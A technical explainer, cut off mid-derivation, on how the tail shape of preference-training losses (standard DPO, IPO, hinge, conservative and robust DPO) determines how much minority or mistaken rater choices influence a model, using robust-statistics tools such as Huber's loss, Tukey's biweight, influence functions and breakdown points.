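# How the tail of a loss function decides whose preferences count in alignment training

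## How people's choices become a training signal

Preference-based alignment methods adjust a language model to fit human judgments of its answers. People read two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. A training program then changes the model until its scores for the responses agree, as far as possible, with those marks. The agreement is never complete, because people make mistakes and differ in taste and values. A formula called the loss function assigns a penalty to every mismatch between score and choice, and its shape determines how strongly each mismatched choice affects the finished model. The shape matters most in the tail, the region where one person's choice strongly contradicts what the model has learned from everyone else. Robust statistics, the study of how far a few unusual observations can shift an estimate, provides the tools for analysing this region.

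The best-known of these methods is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes it as part of post-training, the work developers do on a language model after it has learned to predict text. Developers first train the model on worked examples so that it answers questions instead of continuing them. Preference training then shapes style and other qualities that are hard to quantify, and a newer stage rewards answers that a program can check, such as solutions to mathematics problems. Preference training is therefore used largely where no answer key exists, which is also where we would expect people to disagree.

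### From comparisons to scores

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) established the approach with video games and simulated robots. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of a task, watched pairs of clips lasting a second or two, and said which clip was better. They could also call the clips equal or decline to compare them. Each pair typically took them three to five seconds. The researchers asked for comparisons instead of numerical grades because people found comparisons easier in some tasks, and the results were just as useful.

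In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues applied the method to OpenAI's InstructGPT models. About 40 contractors ranked four to nine responses per prompt, for some 33,000 prompts in total. A ranking of nine responses contains 36 two-way comparisons, so rankings yield a lot of data for the reading time they take.

This process produces preference pairs. Each pair is a prompt with two responses, one of which a rater has marked as preferred. The rater is usually a person but sometimes another model. This report uses an example from Lambert throughout, in which a user has to give a presentation tomorrow and is panicking. One reply bluntly tells the user to practise the slides, get some sleep and stop overthinking. The other is gentle. It calls the panic a normal reaction, suggests one practice run and a couple of points to get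 across, and then recommends rest.

To turn such marks into numbers, nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each response a score *s* and makes the probability of a choice depend on the gap between two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(s_A − s_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. When the gap is 0, the odds are even. Raters should choose A about 88% of the time when the gap is 2, and more than 99% of the time when it is 5. Christiano and colleagues compare the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. Only the gaps matter, since adding the same constant to every score doesn't change any probability.

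The scores come from a reward model, normally a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number for a prompt and response together. Developers fit it by maximum likelihood, which means searching for the parameters that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each preference pair the relevant quantity is the margin:

m = s(preferred response) − s(other response)

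The margin is positive when the model's scores rank the pair as the rater did and negative when they rank it the other way. Maximising the probability of the choices is the same as minimising the sum, over all pairs, of

loss(m) = −log σ(m) = log(1 + e^(−m))

This is the standard loss of preference training, and the yardstick for every alternative to it.

### From scores to behaviour

A reward model only grades. In the next stage of RLHF the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. The language model in this role goes by the name of policy, written π, because it assigns a probability to every possible response. Developers do not let it chase scores without limit, since the reward model is accurate only for responses fairly close to those it was fitted on. They subtract a penalty for moving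 away from a reference policy, the model as it stood before this stage:

maximise: average score − β × (divergence of π from π_ref)

The divergence here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and β sets the strength of the penalty for moving.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches the same objective without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the fact that the penalised problem has an exact solution. For a prompt x and response y, the best policy is

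π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × e^(s(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and solving for the score gives

s(x,y) = β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

Z(x) takes a lot of computation to estimate because it sums over every possible response. But it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt. The remaining part of each score, β times the log ratio of policy to reference policy, is the implicit score. Under DPO, a pair's margin m is the implicit score of the preferred response minus that of the other, and the loss is again log(1 + e^(−m)). Developers can then train the language model directly on the pairs.

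In the exact solution, a gap in scores between two responses multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring one over the other by e^(gap/β). Suppose four raters in five prefer the gentle reply and the scores reflect this exactly, with a gap of log 4, or about 1.39. At β = 1 the odds of the gentle reply rise fourfold, but at β = 0.1 they rise by a factor of 4^10, or about a million. A preference held by one rater in five can therefore nearly disappear from the model's answers even when the scores represent it accurately.

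### One preference pair through one gradient step

Training proceeds by gradient descent. The program computes how the loss would change with a tiny change in each parameter, then moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss. How far a pair moves the parameters therefore depends on the slope of the loss at that pair's margin, and the height of the loss has no direct bearing. For the standard loss the size of the slope is

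pull(m) = 1 / (1 + e^m)

This is exactly the probability that the model gave to the choice the rater did not make.

| Margin | Probability the model gave to the rater's choice | Loss | Pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.7% | 5.01 | 0.99 |
| −2 | 12% | 2.13 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| +2 | 88% | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| +5 | 99.3% | 0.007 | 0.007 |

Suppose the gentle reply currently scores 3 and the blunt one scores 1. If a rater marks the gentle reply as better, the margin is +2 and the pull is 0.12. If training could adjust each score directly, a step size of 0.1 would raise the gentle reply to 3.012 and lower the blunt one to 0.988. If a rater marks the blunt reply as better instead, the margin is −2 and the pull is 0.88, so the same step size would raise the blunt reply to 1.088 and lower the gentle one to 2.912. The second rating moves the scores more than seven times as far as the first.

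In a real network, the scores all depend on the same parameters, so a step taken for this user's presentation also shifts the scores of replies to other anxious users. The pull multiplies that whole change. Statisticians use an influence function to describe the resulting effect of a data point on the fitted parameters. DPO's gradient contains the same factor. Rafailov and colleagues attach some importance to it, reporting that the language model could degenerate when they tried a naive version of the objective without the weighting.

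DPO training usually begins with the policy equal to the reference policy. Every implicit score is then zero, so every margin is zero and every pair's gradient has a weight of one half. No rating contradicts the model until training pushes its pair's margin below zero. This happens mostly through the accumulated weight of other ratings, so a rating that contradicts the model largely contradicts other raters.

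### Many raters, one set of scores

These formulas have no term for who made each choice. RLHF and DPO both assume that a single reward function describes the whole population, which Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) call the preference homogeneity assumption in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*. They prove that this assumption fails even if each type of rater follows a Bradley–Terry model perfectly, because a single Bradley–Terry model cannot in general reproduce a mixture of several.

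*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) treats the rater's identity as one case of "hidden context", information that affects the ratings but never reaches the reward model. It describes a hypothetical college-admissions assistant whose customers are mostly well off. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of US aid for low-income students, so training teaches the assistant to mention it less. This slightly benefits the majority but greatly harms the students who needed the information.

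Preference data usually don't show how much raters disagreed, because they include no vote count for each pair. To limit costs, Ouyang and colleagues had most of their comparisons labelled by a single contractor each. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) looked for public datasets that would allow a comparison between groups of raters and found few. PRISM, a well-known collection, assigns each conversation to one participant, so no two people rate the same item. HelpSteer2 had several raters per item but published combined scores without identifying the raters.

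Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, obtained the individual HelpSteer2 ratings with help from the dataset's creators, and noted that the original release had also left out samples with high disagreement. In these ratings, raters diverged on 24% of the pairs. In MultiPref, which has about 10,000 pairs with four raters each, raters diverged on 39%, already excluding pairs on which everyone saw a tie or only a slight difference.

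Even when annotators agree unanimously, their choice can depend on whom the developer hired. In MultiPref, two ordinary crowdworkers and two screened experts judged every pair of responses. Jha looked at the 2,885 pairs on which the two members of each group agreed with each other, and found that the experts and the crowdworkers preferred opposite responses on 9.2% of them.

When several ratings exist, developers commonly reduce them to a majority vote before training. As Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) write in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, "disagreement collapses into the majority signal". Zhang and colleagues tested training on every individual rating instead and found that it did not help much. Their Bradley–Terry reward models still scored the two responses in a contested pair about as far apart as those in a pair that raters agreed on.

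So the training data doesn't label disagreements between raters as such. Occasionally the same pair appears twice with opposite labels, and the scores can satisfy only one of them. Far more often, two raters judged different prompts by different standards, and one of the resulting pairs fits badly. That pair keeps a negative margin and a high loss however long training continues.

Pairs like this are common. The reward models of Ouyang and colleagues correctly predicted the preferences of the contractors whose choices they were trained on 72.4% of the time, so about 28% of those choices had a negative margin. The contractors agreed with each other about as often, 72.6% of the time.

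### Harder, equally hard, or less?

Under the standard loss, a rating that contradicts the model has more influence on training than one that agrees with it. Christiano and colleagues, who started the field, assumed a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, reasoning that people slip at some constant rate even when the right choice is obvious. Under that assumption, a rating that strongly contradicts the model looks more like a slip as the disagreement grows, and its influence shrinks towards zero. The standard losses of InstructGPT and DPO do not include this allowance for random answers.

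Suppose ten raters judge the two replies to the panicking presenter. Eight prefer the gentle one and two the blunt one, and the scores again start at 3 and 1. Under the standard loss, the eight ratings pull the scores apart with a combined strength of 0.95, and the two pull them together with 1.76. The gap therefore narrows until it reaches 1.39, where the model's probability for the gentle reply matches the raters' 80%. If every rating pulled equally hard, the eight would outweigh the two at any gap, and the gap would keep widening. If ratings pulled less the more they contradicted the scores, the two would lose influence as the gap grew, until the scores were close to what the eight would have produced alone.

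Which of these is best depends on why the two raters disagreed with the other eight. If they clicked on the wrong reply by mistake, the fading pull serves all ten raters, while the standard loss includes the error in the scores. But they may have meant it, perhaps because soothing words grate on them when they are under pressure and they want to be told what to do. In that case, the standard loss keeps their view in the scores and the fading pull removes it. The dataset doesn't show which explanation is right, because it has eight choices for one reply and two for the other either way.

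## What the tail of a loss is, and how hard one data point can pull

Robust statistics began with a simpler problem than preference training. Several people measure the same thing and get different readings, and someone has to choose a single number. No neural network is involved, so we can calculate exactly how a reading that disagrees with the rest affects the result under each loss.

The usual choice is the average. Hampel (2001), in *Robust statistics*, traces its justification to Gauss, who assumed that averaging was a good rule and looked for the pattern of errors that would make it the best one. He arrived at the normal distribution, or bell curve, and within a century almost everybody believed that real errors followed it.

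Real data also contain blunders, such as misplaced decimal points and copying mistakes. Hampel's *Robust Estimation* (1973) reports that a spot check of medical data in a clinic found 8–12% gross errors, and that a study of seismograph readings found 5% that were certainly wrong and another 2% that looked suspicious. Hampel concluded that 5–10% wrong values were "the rule rather than the exception".

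In 1960, the American statistician John Tukey contaminated normal readings with a few drawn from a distribution with three times the spread. Fewer than two such readings in a thousand were enough to reverse the ranking of two standard measures of spread. Peter Huber and Frank Hampel developed this observation into a theory over the following decade. *John W. Tukey's Contributions to Robust Statistics* (Huber, 2002) credits Tukey with seeing that the results of some classical procedures can change drastically when their assumptions are violated in ways hardly anyone would notice.

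### An estimate is a balance of slopes

Suppose five people score the blunt reply to the panicking presenter from 1 to 10, and their scores are 1, 2, 2, 3 and 10. Any single estimate θ leaves each score x with a residual, r = x − θ. A loss function ρ(r) puts a price on each residual, and the best estimate is the one with the lowest total price. At that point a small move of θ in either direction brings no further saving, so the slopes of the loss at the five scores must cancel:

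sum of ψ(x − θ) over all scores = 0, where ψ is the slope of ρ

Statisticians call the result an M-estimate. *The Threshold Breakdown Point* (Ke and Avella Medina, 2026) defines it by the same two conditions, that the total loss is at a minimum and that the slopes sum to zero. Each score pulls the estimate toward itself with a strength equal to the size of the loss's slope at that score's residual. As in a gradient step, only the slope matters, so the pull of a score far from the others depends on how steep the tail of the loss is. In preference training, the margin takes the place of the residual.

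The squared loss, ½r², has slope r, so a score pulls in proportion to its distance. The pulls balance at the mean, here 3.6. The four low scores pull down with strengths of 2.6, 1.6, 1.6 and 0.6, and the 10 pulls up with a strength equal to their total, 6.4.

The absolute loss, |r|, has a slope of +1 or −1 at every distance, so balance depends only on how many scores lie on each side, and the estimate is the median, 2. The 10 and the 3 each count only as one person who wanted a higher number.

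Huber's loss joins the two shapes at a threshold k. Wang and Burke (2019), in *Measuring Average Treatment Effect from Heavy-tailed Data*, write it as

ρ(r) = ½r² for |r| ≤ k, and k(|r| − ½k) beyond that

The slope of the Huber loss rises with the size of the residual up to a threshold k and stays at k beyond it. With k = 1, the total loss for the scores 1, 2, 2, 3 and 10 is smallest at 7/3, or about 2.33. The 1 and the 10 are both more than 1 away from this value, so they pull with equal strength in opposite directions and cancel. The 2, 2 and 3 are all within 1 of it, and 7/3 is their average.

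Tukey's biweight goes further and lets the pull fall back to zero. With a cutoff c, its slope is

ψ(r) = r(1 − r²/c²)² for |r| ≤ c, and 0 beyond that

The pull grows until the residual reaches about 0.45c, then declines to zero at the cutoff. The loss levels off at c²/6, so with a cutoff of 4, residuals of 8 and 800 add the same loss. The estimate with this cutoff is 2, the same as if the fifth person had never answered.

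### Influence and breakdown

In 1968 Hampel asked what happens to an estimate when a tiny share of a new kind of data point is added. *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation* (Hampel, 1974) treats the answer as essentially the first derivative of the estimator. *A theoretical framework for M-posteriors* (2025) gives the usual formal definition, which gives the original data distribution F a share of 1 − ε and puts the remaining share ε at a single point x. The influence function at x is the rate at which the estimate changes as ε grows from zero.

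For an M-estimate, the calculation takes two lines. The estimate after the mixing has to satisfy

(1 − ε) × average of ψ(X − θ) + ε × ψ(x − θ) = 0

where X runs over the original data. Differentiating with respect to ε at zero gives

influence of x = ψ(x − θ) / average of ψ′(X − θ)

The numerator is the slope of the loss at the new point. The denominator measures how quickly the opposing pull from the rest of the data grows as the estimate moves. With Huber's loss, for example, the estimate from 1, 2, 2 and 3 is 2. Adding a 10 pulls the estimate upward with strength 1. As it rises, the 2, 2 and 3 together add three units of opposing pull for every unit of movement, while the 1 adds nothing because its pull is already at the limit. The estimate stops after a third of a unit, at 2.33.

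Around 1970, Tukey proposed the sensitivity curve, a version for small datasets. It adds one observation and multiplies the resulting change in the estimate by the new number of observations. Adding the 10 gives a value of 8 under the squared loss, 1.67 under Huber's loss, and 0 under the absolute loss and the biweight. If a stuck key turns the fifth person's 10 into 100, the value under the squared loss rises to 98 and the mean rises to 21.6. The other three estimates do not change.

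A loss has bounded influence in this setting if its slope never exceeds some fixed value. The absolute, Huber and biweight losses all qualify. Of these, only the biweight is also redescending, meaning that a point's pull returns towards zero as the point becomes more extreme.

The influence function describes the effect of a small amount of contamination. For larger amounts, Hampel introduced the breakdown point, the largest share of arbitrary data that an estimate can tolerate before it becomes totally unreliable. A single false score can move the mean any distance, so the mean's breakdown point is 0 in a large dataset. Under Huber's loss, each false score pulls on the estimate with strength at most k. If the false scores moved the estimate far from the other scores, each of those would pull back with strength k. The false scores can therefore move the estimate arbitrarily far only if they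 are at least as numerous as the others, so the breakdown point is 1/2. The same argument applies to the median.

For the biweight, the height of the loss determines the estimate, because there can be several balance points and the estimate is the one with the lowest total loss. Each score beyond the cutoff adds the same fixed amount to that total. The estimate moves to a cluster of false scores once the total loss there is no higher than the total loss at the honest group. For this to happen, the cluster must make up nearly half of the data if the honest scores lie close together, and less if they are spread out.

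| Loss | Pull at residual 0.5 | At 2 | At 3 | At 8 | Breakdown point | Estimate from 1, 2, 2, 3, 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared | 0.5 | 2 | 3 | 8 | 0 | 3.6 |
| Absolute | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 2 |
| Huber, threshold 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 2.33 |
| Biweight, cutoff 4 | 0.48 | 1.13 | 0.57 | 0 | up to 1/2 | 2 |

No estimate that shifts along with its data can have a breakdown point above 1/2. If slightly more than half of the scores are replaced with a copy of the others shifted up by 50 points, the dataset contains two groups of the same shape, and no one can tell from the numbers alone which is original. The larger group counts as the good data only by convention, because the theory requires one of them to be.

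Some statisticians came to treat a breakdown point near 1/2 as a goal in itself. Huber, who helped introduce the small-sample version of the concept, thought that insisting on this uncritically was as foolish as using a procedure whose breakdown point is below 5%. Ke and Avella Medina object that the breakdown point concerns only the worst case, in which the estimate moves without limit, while a much smaller shift would already worry most users. Their threshold breakdown point is the share of the data that someone would have to change to move the estimate by a chosen amount. The two measures differ greatly once the unusual observations are a sizeable group of people.

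### When the outlier is a camp

Suppose 100 people rate how blunt an assistant should be with a panicking user, on a scale from 0 (gentle) to 1 (blunt). Sixty answer 0 and forty answer 1, and none of the answers is a mistake or an outlier. The mean is 0.4 and the median is 0. With only two positions, the median is the majority's answer, and it would still be 0 if the forty had not answered.

The median's breakdown point is still 1/2, but its threshold breakdown point for a shift of 1 is only 0.1. If ten people move from 0 to 1, the vote is tied and any value between 0 and 1 is a valid median. One more person settles it at 1. The same ten changes move the mean from 0.4 to 0.5. The median is therefore well protected against a few absurd answers, but a small swing between two camps of similar size can move it from one end of the scale to the other, because no one is in the middle.

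Huber's loss covers the whole range between these two results. If the threshold k is at least 0.6, every residual lies within it and the estimate is the mean. Below 0.6, the forty people at 1 are past the threshold, so each pulls upward with strength k, while each of the sixty at 0 pulls downward with strength θ. The pulls balance when

0.4k = 0.6θ, or θ = ⅔k

A threshold of 0.3 gives an estimate of 0.2, and a threshold of 0.03 gives 0.02. The minority's effect on the estimate is therefore proportional to the threshold, which the analyst chose, perhaps with typing errors in mind. The threshold of 1 that limited the effect of the score of 10 would have left these forty people their full weight.

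Zhao, Rehn and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Learning through Bounded Adaptive Clipping*, show how a training program can move through this whole range by itself. They study differential privacy, a way of training models that reveal little about any one person's record. These programs clip gradients, meaning they shorten any record's contribution to a training step if it exceeds a limit, and then add enough random noise to hide a contribution of that size. A good limit is hard to choose in advance, so some methods adjust it during training based on how many gradients exceed it.

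The researchers tried this on a toy problem without noise. About 60% of the points lay near 0 and 40% near 1, and the program estimated their mean with the squared loss. The gradient of the squared loss is the residual, so clipping it at a limit C gives the gradient of Huber's loss with threshold C. The program also divided each clipped gradient by C so that a smaller limit would not slow training. The target was for half of the gradients to exceed C, and the program shrank C whenever fewer than half did.

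The program can't reach that target here, because when the pulls balance, the majority's gradients have size ⅔C and only the minority's 40% exceed the limit. When the program shrinks the limit, the estimate moves closer to the majority, and the majority's gradients fall under the new limit too. In the experiment, the estimate fell from about 0.4, the true mean, to 0. Zhao and colleagues describe the result as effectively a majority vote. When they set a floor on the limit, the estimate stayed at about 0.4. They add that a different target could have included the minority too, but the developer would need to know roughly how large the minority was, and the calculation is unreliable for small minorities. The method also lost accuracy on the hardest class in a set of clothing images.

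Whether 0 is a failure depends on what the number is for. If a thermometer reads 0 six times and 1 four times because of a loose wire, 0 may well be the right answer. Hampel wrote in his 1973 survey that robust methods do not apply when the members of a population really do differ in the characteristic being measured and the analyst wants its average, as with income. Robust estimation concentrates on "the behaviour of the bulk of the data", so it estimates something other than the average income an economist wants.

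Tukey advised routinely running a classical and a robust method side by side. As Huber relays it, "when they differ, you should think hard". A gap between a mean of 0.4 and a median of 0 is a good reason to look at the individual answers, and a program that only minimises one loss will never prompt anyone to do so.

### Heavy-tailed errors call for gentle losses

In statistics, "tail" can also refer to part of an error distribution, which has a heavy tail if very large errors are fairly common. The two meanings are easy to confuse because a distribution with a heavier tail corresponds to a loss that is less steep in its tail.

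Maximum likelihood links the tail of a loss to the tail of an error distribution. If errors r have probability density f, maximising the likelihood means minimising the sum of −log f(r), so a density that falls quickly produces a loss that rises quickly. The normal distribution, with density proportional to e^(−r²/2), gives the squared loss. The Laplace distribution, with density proportional to e^(−|r|), gives the absolute loss. The t-distribution with three degrees of freedom has a much heavier tail, and its loss grows only logarithmically.

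| Error distribution | Density at a residual of 8, compared with 0 | Loss at 8 | Pull at 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | about 1 in 80 trillion | 32 | 8 |
| Laplace | about 1 in 3,000 | 8 | 1 |
| t, three degrees of freedom | about 1 in 500 | 6.2 | 0.48 |

If errors are normal, a residual of 8 is almost impossible, so it is worth moving the estimate almost any distance to reduce it. If errors have a heavy tail, large residuals occur occasionally, and the estimate can stay where it is. The t-distribution even has a redescending pull, since the slope of its loss, 4r / (3 + r²), shrinks towards zero as r becomes large.

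This is why people who expect heavy-tailed data choose losses with flatter tails. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Heavy-Tailed Linear Bandits*, study programs that repeatedly choose among options and observe a noisy reward each time. That noise can be heavy-tailed in settings such as financial markets and online advertising, so their method replaces the squared loss with Huber's, which grows only linearly. Christiano and colleagues made the same kind of assumption when they allowed for a 10% chance of a random answer, which treats raters as a heavy-tailed source of error.

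Careful measurements can have heavy tails too. Hampel's 1973 survey cites Harold Jeffreys's analysis of nine long series of such measurements, which suggested t-distributions with about five to nine degrees of freedom. Their tails are lighter than the one in the table but heavier than a normal distribution's. On data like these, the mean is 80–93% as efficient as the best possible estimate.

### What protection costs

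The precision lost by using a robust estimate is usually measured as efficiency. An estimate with 80% efficiency needs 100 observations to reach the precision that the best estimate gets from 80. When errors are exactly normal, the mean is the best estimate and the median has an efficiency of only about 64%, because it uses the order of the observations and discards most of the information in their distances. Huber's loss keeps 95% efficiency on normal data at the standard threshold of 1.345 standard deviations, which Wang and Burke use.

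When the data are contaminated so that 10% of the readings have three times the usual spread, the mean's efficiency falls to about 70% and the median does better. A trimmed mean, which drops the top and bottom 6% of readings before averaging, stays above about 95% across the whole range from no contamination to 10%. Under Huber's loss, distant outliers keep their maximum pull no matter how far out they are, and Hampel (in the 2001 overview) puts the avoidable loss of efficiency at 10–20% in typical cases. Redescending losses recover most of that efficiency.

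Efficiency describes the scatter of an estimate around its target. A more serious problem for preference data is that the target can move. If the unusual observations fall equally on both sides, reducing their pull barely moves the estimate, because the reductions cancel. If they fall mostly on one side, reducing their pull shifts the estimate away from them. Huber's original analysis assumed symmetric contamination, under which only the scatter matters. Fraiman, Yohai and Zamar (2001) dropped this assumption in *Optimal Robust M-Estimates of Location*, so they had to weigh bias against variance.

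Wang and Burke faced this problem at eBay when they wanted to know whether changes to the website raised average spending. In their sample, 89% of the customers who bought anything spent less than $200 over two weeks, while the top 1% spent between $1,250 and a couple of hundred thousand dollars and accounted for 28% of the total. These top spenders dominate the mean and make it very noisy, but they are real customers whose spending counts toward the company's average revenue. Wang and Burke object to capping spending because a cap can give a customer who spends over a million dollars the same weight as one who spends about a thousand. They also reject the median because it is a biased estimate of the mean when errors are lopsided. They settle on Huber's loss as a compromise.

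For the 60/40 camps, the median's bias is the distance from 0.4 to 0. Collecting more answers in the same proportions would make the estimate more precise but would not reduce that bias.

Redescending losses are also harder to minimize, because they can have several local minima. Under the biweight with a cutoff of 4, the scores 1, 2, 2, 3 and 10 have one minimum at 2, with a total loss of 3.6. They have another at 10, where the four low scores are past the cutoff and have no pull, but the total loss is 10.7. A program that starts near 10 and only moves downhill will stay there, even though 2 is clearly better. The two camps, sixty people at 0 and forty at 1, also produce two minima if the cutoff is below 1, so a program that starts near one camp ignores the other. Hampel warns that such losses need a reliable starting value, especially when there are many parameters to estimate.

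How fast the pull declines also matters. Where ψ is falling, ψ′ is negative, so points there reduce the denominator of the influence function, which makes the estimate more sensitive to all the other points. Huber considers the biweight's descent too steep and suspects the biweight became popular because its curve looks smoother and simpler. Hampel's design, called 25A, has a pull that rises until 2.5 times a robust measure of spread, stays level until 4.5 times, and then declines slowly to zero at 9.5 times.

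### From a single number to a model

So far the estimate has been one number, so limiting the slope of the loss has limited each point's influence. The guarantee is weaker when a model predicts a different value for each input. One example is a line through the origin, y = bx, fitted with Huber's loss and a threshold of 1. Changing b changes the prediction for a point in proportion to its x, so each point pulls on b with strength ψ(residual) × x. Four points at x = 1 can pull with a combined strength of at most 4. One point at x = 100 pulls with a strength of 100 as long as its residual exceeds 1. The fitted line therefore passes within 0.04 of that point, whatever the y-values of the other four.

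Statisticians call such observations leverage points. *Statistical consistency and asymptotic normality for high-dimensional robust M-estimators* (2015) states that a bounded slope limits the influence of an outcome when the inputs are fixed and only the recorded outcomes can be wrong. If the inputs can also be arbitrary, one bad observation can break an estimate based on any convex loss, including the squared, absolute and Huber losses. Hampel mentions methods that limit the effect of unusual inputs, but their breakdown point is at most one divided by the number of parameters, which is close to zero for a language model with billions of parameters.

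A preference pair also has something like leverage, because its gradient is the slope of the loss multiplied by the margin's sensitivity to the model's parameters. A mistaken choice between two ordinary replies changes only the slope, but someone who also writes the prompt and the responses can affect both factors. Clipping the whole gradient, as Zhao and colleagues did in their experiment, limits the product of the two, whereas a loss with a flatter tail limits only the slope.

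## The tails of the losses used in preference training

A numeric score can be an outlier because of its size, like the 10 among the scores 1, 2, 2, 3 and 10, which a stuck key could turn into 100. When a rater chooses between two responses, the label has only two possible values, so how much of an outlier it is depends on the model. The choice is an outlier if the model confidently ranks the two responses the other way, which means that the pair's margin is very negative.

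Under DPO, mostly other ratings push a pair's margin below zero, so an outlier in preference data is partly a product of training. Recording errors also matter most where the right answer is most obvious, because swapping the two responses changes the margin from m to −m. An accidental click on a close call might change the margin from 0.1 to −0.1, while the same mistake on an obvious pair might change it from 5 to −5.

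All of these losses take the margin as input, so we can compare their pulls directly. Multiplying a whole loss by a constant has the same effect as changing the step size, so the important quantity is each loss's pull in the tail relative to its pull near zero.

### Pulls that grow or level off

*On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) treats reward modelling as a classification problem, in which the model predicts which of two responses the rater marked as better. Any two-class classification loss is then a candidate for training the model. Earlier work taking this view focused on convex losses, whose slope never decreases, such as the exponential, squared and logistic losses.

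The exponential loss, e^(−m), has a pull equal to the loss itself. At a margin of −5 the pull is about 148, as much as that of 148 pairs at a margin of zero combined. The loss suits data in which every label is right and the developer wants the model to reproduce all of them. If any labels are wrong, a few pairs can dominate training.

The squared loss appears in a method called IPO (identity preference optimization). Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, describe IPO as a way of learning from preferences without relying on the Bradley–Terry model. In terms of the margin, and up to a constant factor, its loss and pull are

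loss(m) = ½(m − ½)², pull(m) = ½ − m

The pull of the squared loss changes sign at a margin of ½, so training shrinks any larger margin. When every rater agrees, the logistic loss keeps widening the gap between the two scores forever, while the squared loss stops at ½. As the margin falls below ½, the pull of the squared loss grows without limit, from 5.5 at a margin of −5 to 10.5 at −10.

The logistic loss of standard DPO has a pull of σ(−m), which rises towards 1 as the margin m falls, so its tail is almost a straight line, like that of Huber's loss. The hinge loss, max(0, 1 − m), has a pull of exactly 1 until the preferred response is ahead by a margin of 1, and none after that. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, list it as the loss of SLiC, an alternative to DPO that combines it with a regularisation term. In the far tail, the logistic and hinge losses have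 practically the same pull on a contradicting pair, about 1 whether its margin is −5 or −50.

A limit on the pull does not guarantee a small effect on the scores. Suppose again that eight raters prefer the gentle reply and two the blunt one, and that the standard loss has settled at a gap of log 4, or 1.39. A third vote for the blunt reply lowers the gap to log(8/3), or 0.98. A ninth vote for the gentle reply raises it only to log(9/2), or 1.50. The influence function shows why. For a single gap fitted with the logistic loss, where a share p of raters prefers the gentle reply, the average opposing pull grows at the rate p(1 − p) as the gap moves. Dividing each vote's pull by this rate gives

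influence of a vote for the blunt reply = −1 / (1 − p)
influence of a vote for the gentle reply = 1 / p

With p = 0.8 these are −5 and 1.25. With p = 0.999 the first is −1,000, although the pull behind it is still below 1. When nearly everyone agrees, each of the other ratings has almost no pull, so they barely counteract it.

A convex loss cannot reduce the influence of a contradicting pair as the margin falls, because its slope can only stay the same or get steeper. A redescending loss can, because its slope shrinks toward zero in the tail, but this makes it non-convex, so gradient descent is no longer guaranteed to find the best fit.

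### Correcting for a known flip rate

Chowdhury and colleagues assume that each recorded preference is the reverse of the true one with probability ε, where ε is below one half. This flip rate is the same for every pair, however obvious the choice. Their theory also assumes that the developer knows ε, but in practice they tune it by cross-validation, trying several values and checking each on data held back from training.

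Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ROPO*, work out what such flips do to standard DPO. If the true probability of preferring the gentle reply is p, the best fit to the flipped data gives it a probability of

p + (1 − 2p)ε

With p = 80% and ε = 10%, the result is 74%. Flips always move the fitted probability towards one half. Developers can use ε in the loss in at least three ways, which produce very different tails.

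The most direct is to write the flips into the probability of each label and take the negative logarithm:

loss(m) = −log[(1 − ε)σ(m) + εσ(−m)]

pull(m) = (1 − 2ε)σ(m)σ(−m) / [ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(m)]

If the loss assumes that a fraction ε of labels are flipped, the model gives the recorded label a probability of at least ε, however negative the margin. The loss therefore levels off at −log ε, and its gradient shrinks to zero. With ε = 0.1, the gradient's magnitude peaks at 0.5, where the model gives the rater's choice a probability of one quarter before allowing for flips. At a margin of −5 it has fallen to 0.05. Christiano and colleagues made this kind of allowance in 2017. They assumed a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, which is a flip rate of 5% because a random answer is right half the time.

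Chowdhury and colleagues set this loss aside because its average over the flips differs from the loss on clean labels. This difference alone doesn't make the fitted scores wrong. If 74% of the recorded labels favour the gentle reply, this loss is lowest when the bracket equals 0.74, which happens at σ(m) = 0.80, the true value.

Conservative DPO, which Eric Mitchell, one of DPO's inventors, proposed in 2023, moves the logarithm inside the average. Write L(m) for the standard loss, log(1 + e^(−m)). The conservative loss is a mixture of the losses for the recorded label and its reverse:

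loss(m) = (1 − ε)L(m) + εL(−m) = L(m) + εm

pull(m) = σ(−m) − ε

The shorter form of the loss follows because L(−m) = L(m) + m. The pull equals DPO's pull minus ε. It reaches zero when the model gives the recorded choice a probability of 1 − ε, so the loss never pushes the model to be more confident than that. This is label smoothing, a common remedy for overfitting in classification. In the tail, the pull approaches 1 − ε, slightly below DPO's limit of 1.

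However, the conservative loss adds to the effect of flipped labels instead of correcting it. It equals the average loss after flipping a share ε of the labels at random, so if the data already contain such flips, training behaves as if the labels had gone through a second round of random flips. In the example, the flips lower 80% to 74%, and the conservative loss lowers 74% to about 69%.

Robust DPO, the method of Chowdhury and colleagues, subtracts the reversed loss instead of adding it:

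loss(m) = [(1 − ε)L(m) − εL(−m)] / (1 − 2ε) = L(m) − εm / (1 − 2ε)

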